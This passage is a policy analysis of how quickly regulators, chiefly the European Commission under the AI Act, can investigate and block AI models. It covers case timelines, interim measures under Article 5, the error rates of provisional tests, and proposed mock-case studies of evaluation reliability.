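Authorities seldom reveal when they first became worried, so most of the times below start when they opened a case or review.

| Structure and example | Time to a published finding | Time to a binding decision |
|---|---|---|
| Testing institute: AISI and GPT-6.2 Astra | Less than a month after the model's launch | None possible |
| Scientific centre and enforcer: TikTok | 24 months to preliminary findings on addictive design, 32 months to those on rabbit holes | None yet |
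| Scientific centre and enforcer: X's blue tick and advertising archive | Up to 24 months | 24 months |
| Technologists in an agency: Google's Privacy Sandbox | 53 months, to the full analysis of the tests | 13 months, to binding commitments |
| Bank supervisor: the ECB's review of models | About five years, to the final totals | Sooner for individual banks |
| Single office: the summer 2026 AI attacks | None after about five months | None after about five months |

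The examples differ too much to rank the structures precisely. AISI measured an ability, which is much simpler than proving a breach of the law, and the ECB reviewed models at 65 banks. But the gap between weeks and years is too large for those differences to fully explain. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, launched Mythos 5 in June and released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. At that rate, a developer could release about a dozen models in the 32 months that the Commission took to reach its rabbit hole findings.

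An unusually fast case under the AI Act might allow two weeks for the developer to answer questions, six weeks to get access and run tests, and four weeks to write the preliminary findings. The developer would then have three weeks to reply, and the Commission eight weeks to decide. The whole case would take 23 weeks, during which the developer might release two new models.

The developer's right to reply takes only three of those 23 weeks, so abolishing it would save little time. Legal safeguards cause more delay indirectly, because officials who expect a court challenge spend longer collecting evidence. Some of that extra time is worthwhile, as the Commission learned from the Intel case.

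Court challenges delay enforcement less than their length suggests, because suing does not automatically suspend an EU decision. An order to change a model would still apply while the judges considered the case. But if the order was wrong, a late victory may do the company little good. Even under a fast-track procedure, an EU court took about nine months to rule on Tetra Laval's case in 2002.

A late fine can still deter developers, but a fine in 2030 would not protect anyone from a model on sale today. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each new step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time in court. A developer that hides an incident therefore cannot escape a fine by withdrawing the model.

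### Blocking a model on a provisional finding

The Commission addresses this problem in Article 5 of the July regulation, which lets it order interim measures before it opens a case if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest protected by the AI Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence appears to show one but has not been fully tested.

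Article 5 sets no maximum length for such an order and does not require the Commission to hear the developer first, although the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a general right to be heard before a decision that harms them. A developer could ask the courts to suspend the order. It could also argue that the AI Act let the Commission write detailed rules for evaluations and fines, but not create this power. That objection is serious enough that a cautious Commission might hesitate to use Article 5 except in an emergency.

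The Commission has rarely used a similar power in competition cases. In 2001 it ordered IMS Health to license its system for organising pharmaceutical sales data, but a judge suspended the order within months and the Commission later withdrew it. It did not issue another such order until 2019, when it told the chip maker Broadcom to stop applying certain terms in its contracts.

A provisional finding about an AI model could easily be wrong. For example, a quick test might flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the Commission tested 1,000 models and 50 were dangerous, the test would flag 45 of the dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so only 32% of the flagged models would be dangerous.

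Blocking all of those models might still be sensible. With 95 wrong orders for every 45 correct ones, the policy does more good than harm if a correct order prevents more than about twice the damage that a wrong one causes. This is easier to believe of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon than of one that sometimes gives poor medical advice. If a second test had the same accuracy and independent errors, 81% of the models flagged by both tests would be flagged correctly. The Commission could therefore block a model for a few weeks while a different team repeated the test, and lift the order if that team found nothing.

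### Evidence that would settle the point

A court judgment on a frontier model evaluation would be the best evidence of whether findings survive legal challenge, but it may be years away. Researchers could learn something sooner from a mock case, in which they plant several errors in a real evaluation and give groups of outside experts 21 days to find them. Some groups could rerun the test, while others would get only the documents. If the experts with only documents missed most of the errors, the Commission would have to offer more than access to the file. Giving the same evaluation to an internal review panel would show whether the Commission could catch its own mistakes before a challenge.

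The Commission could provide useful evidence about its internal checks by publishing the chief economist's advice and the peer review panels' recommendations in cases that have finished in court, with business secrets removed. In the Intel case, readers could then see whether anyone objected to applying one quarter's result to five years. If the experts objected and the case team ignored them, that would be a strong argument for giving AI evaluators the right to publish their own conclusions. If nobody noticed the problem, moving the experts to a separate body would have made less difference than letting Intel's economists examine the analysis properly before the Commission decided.
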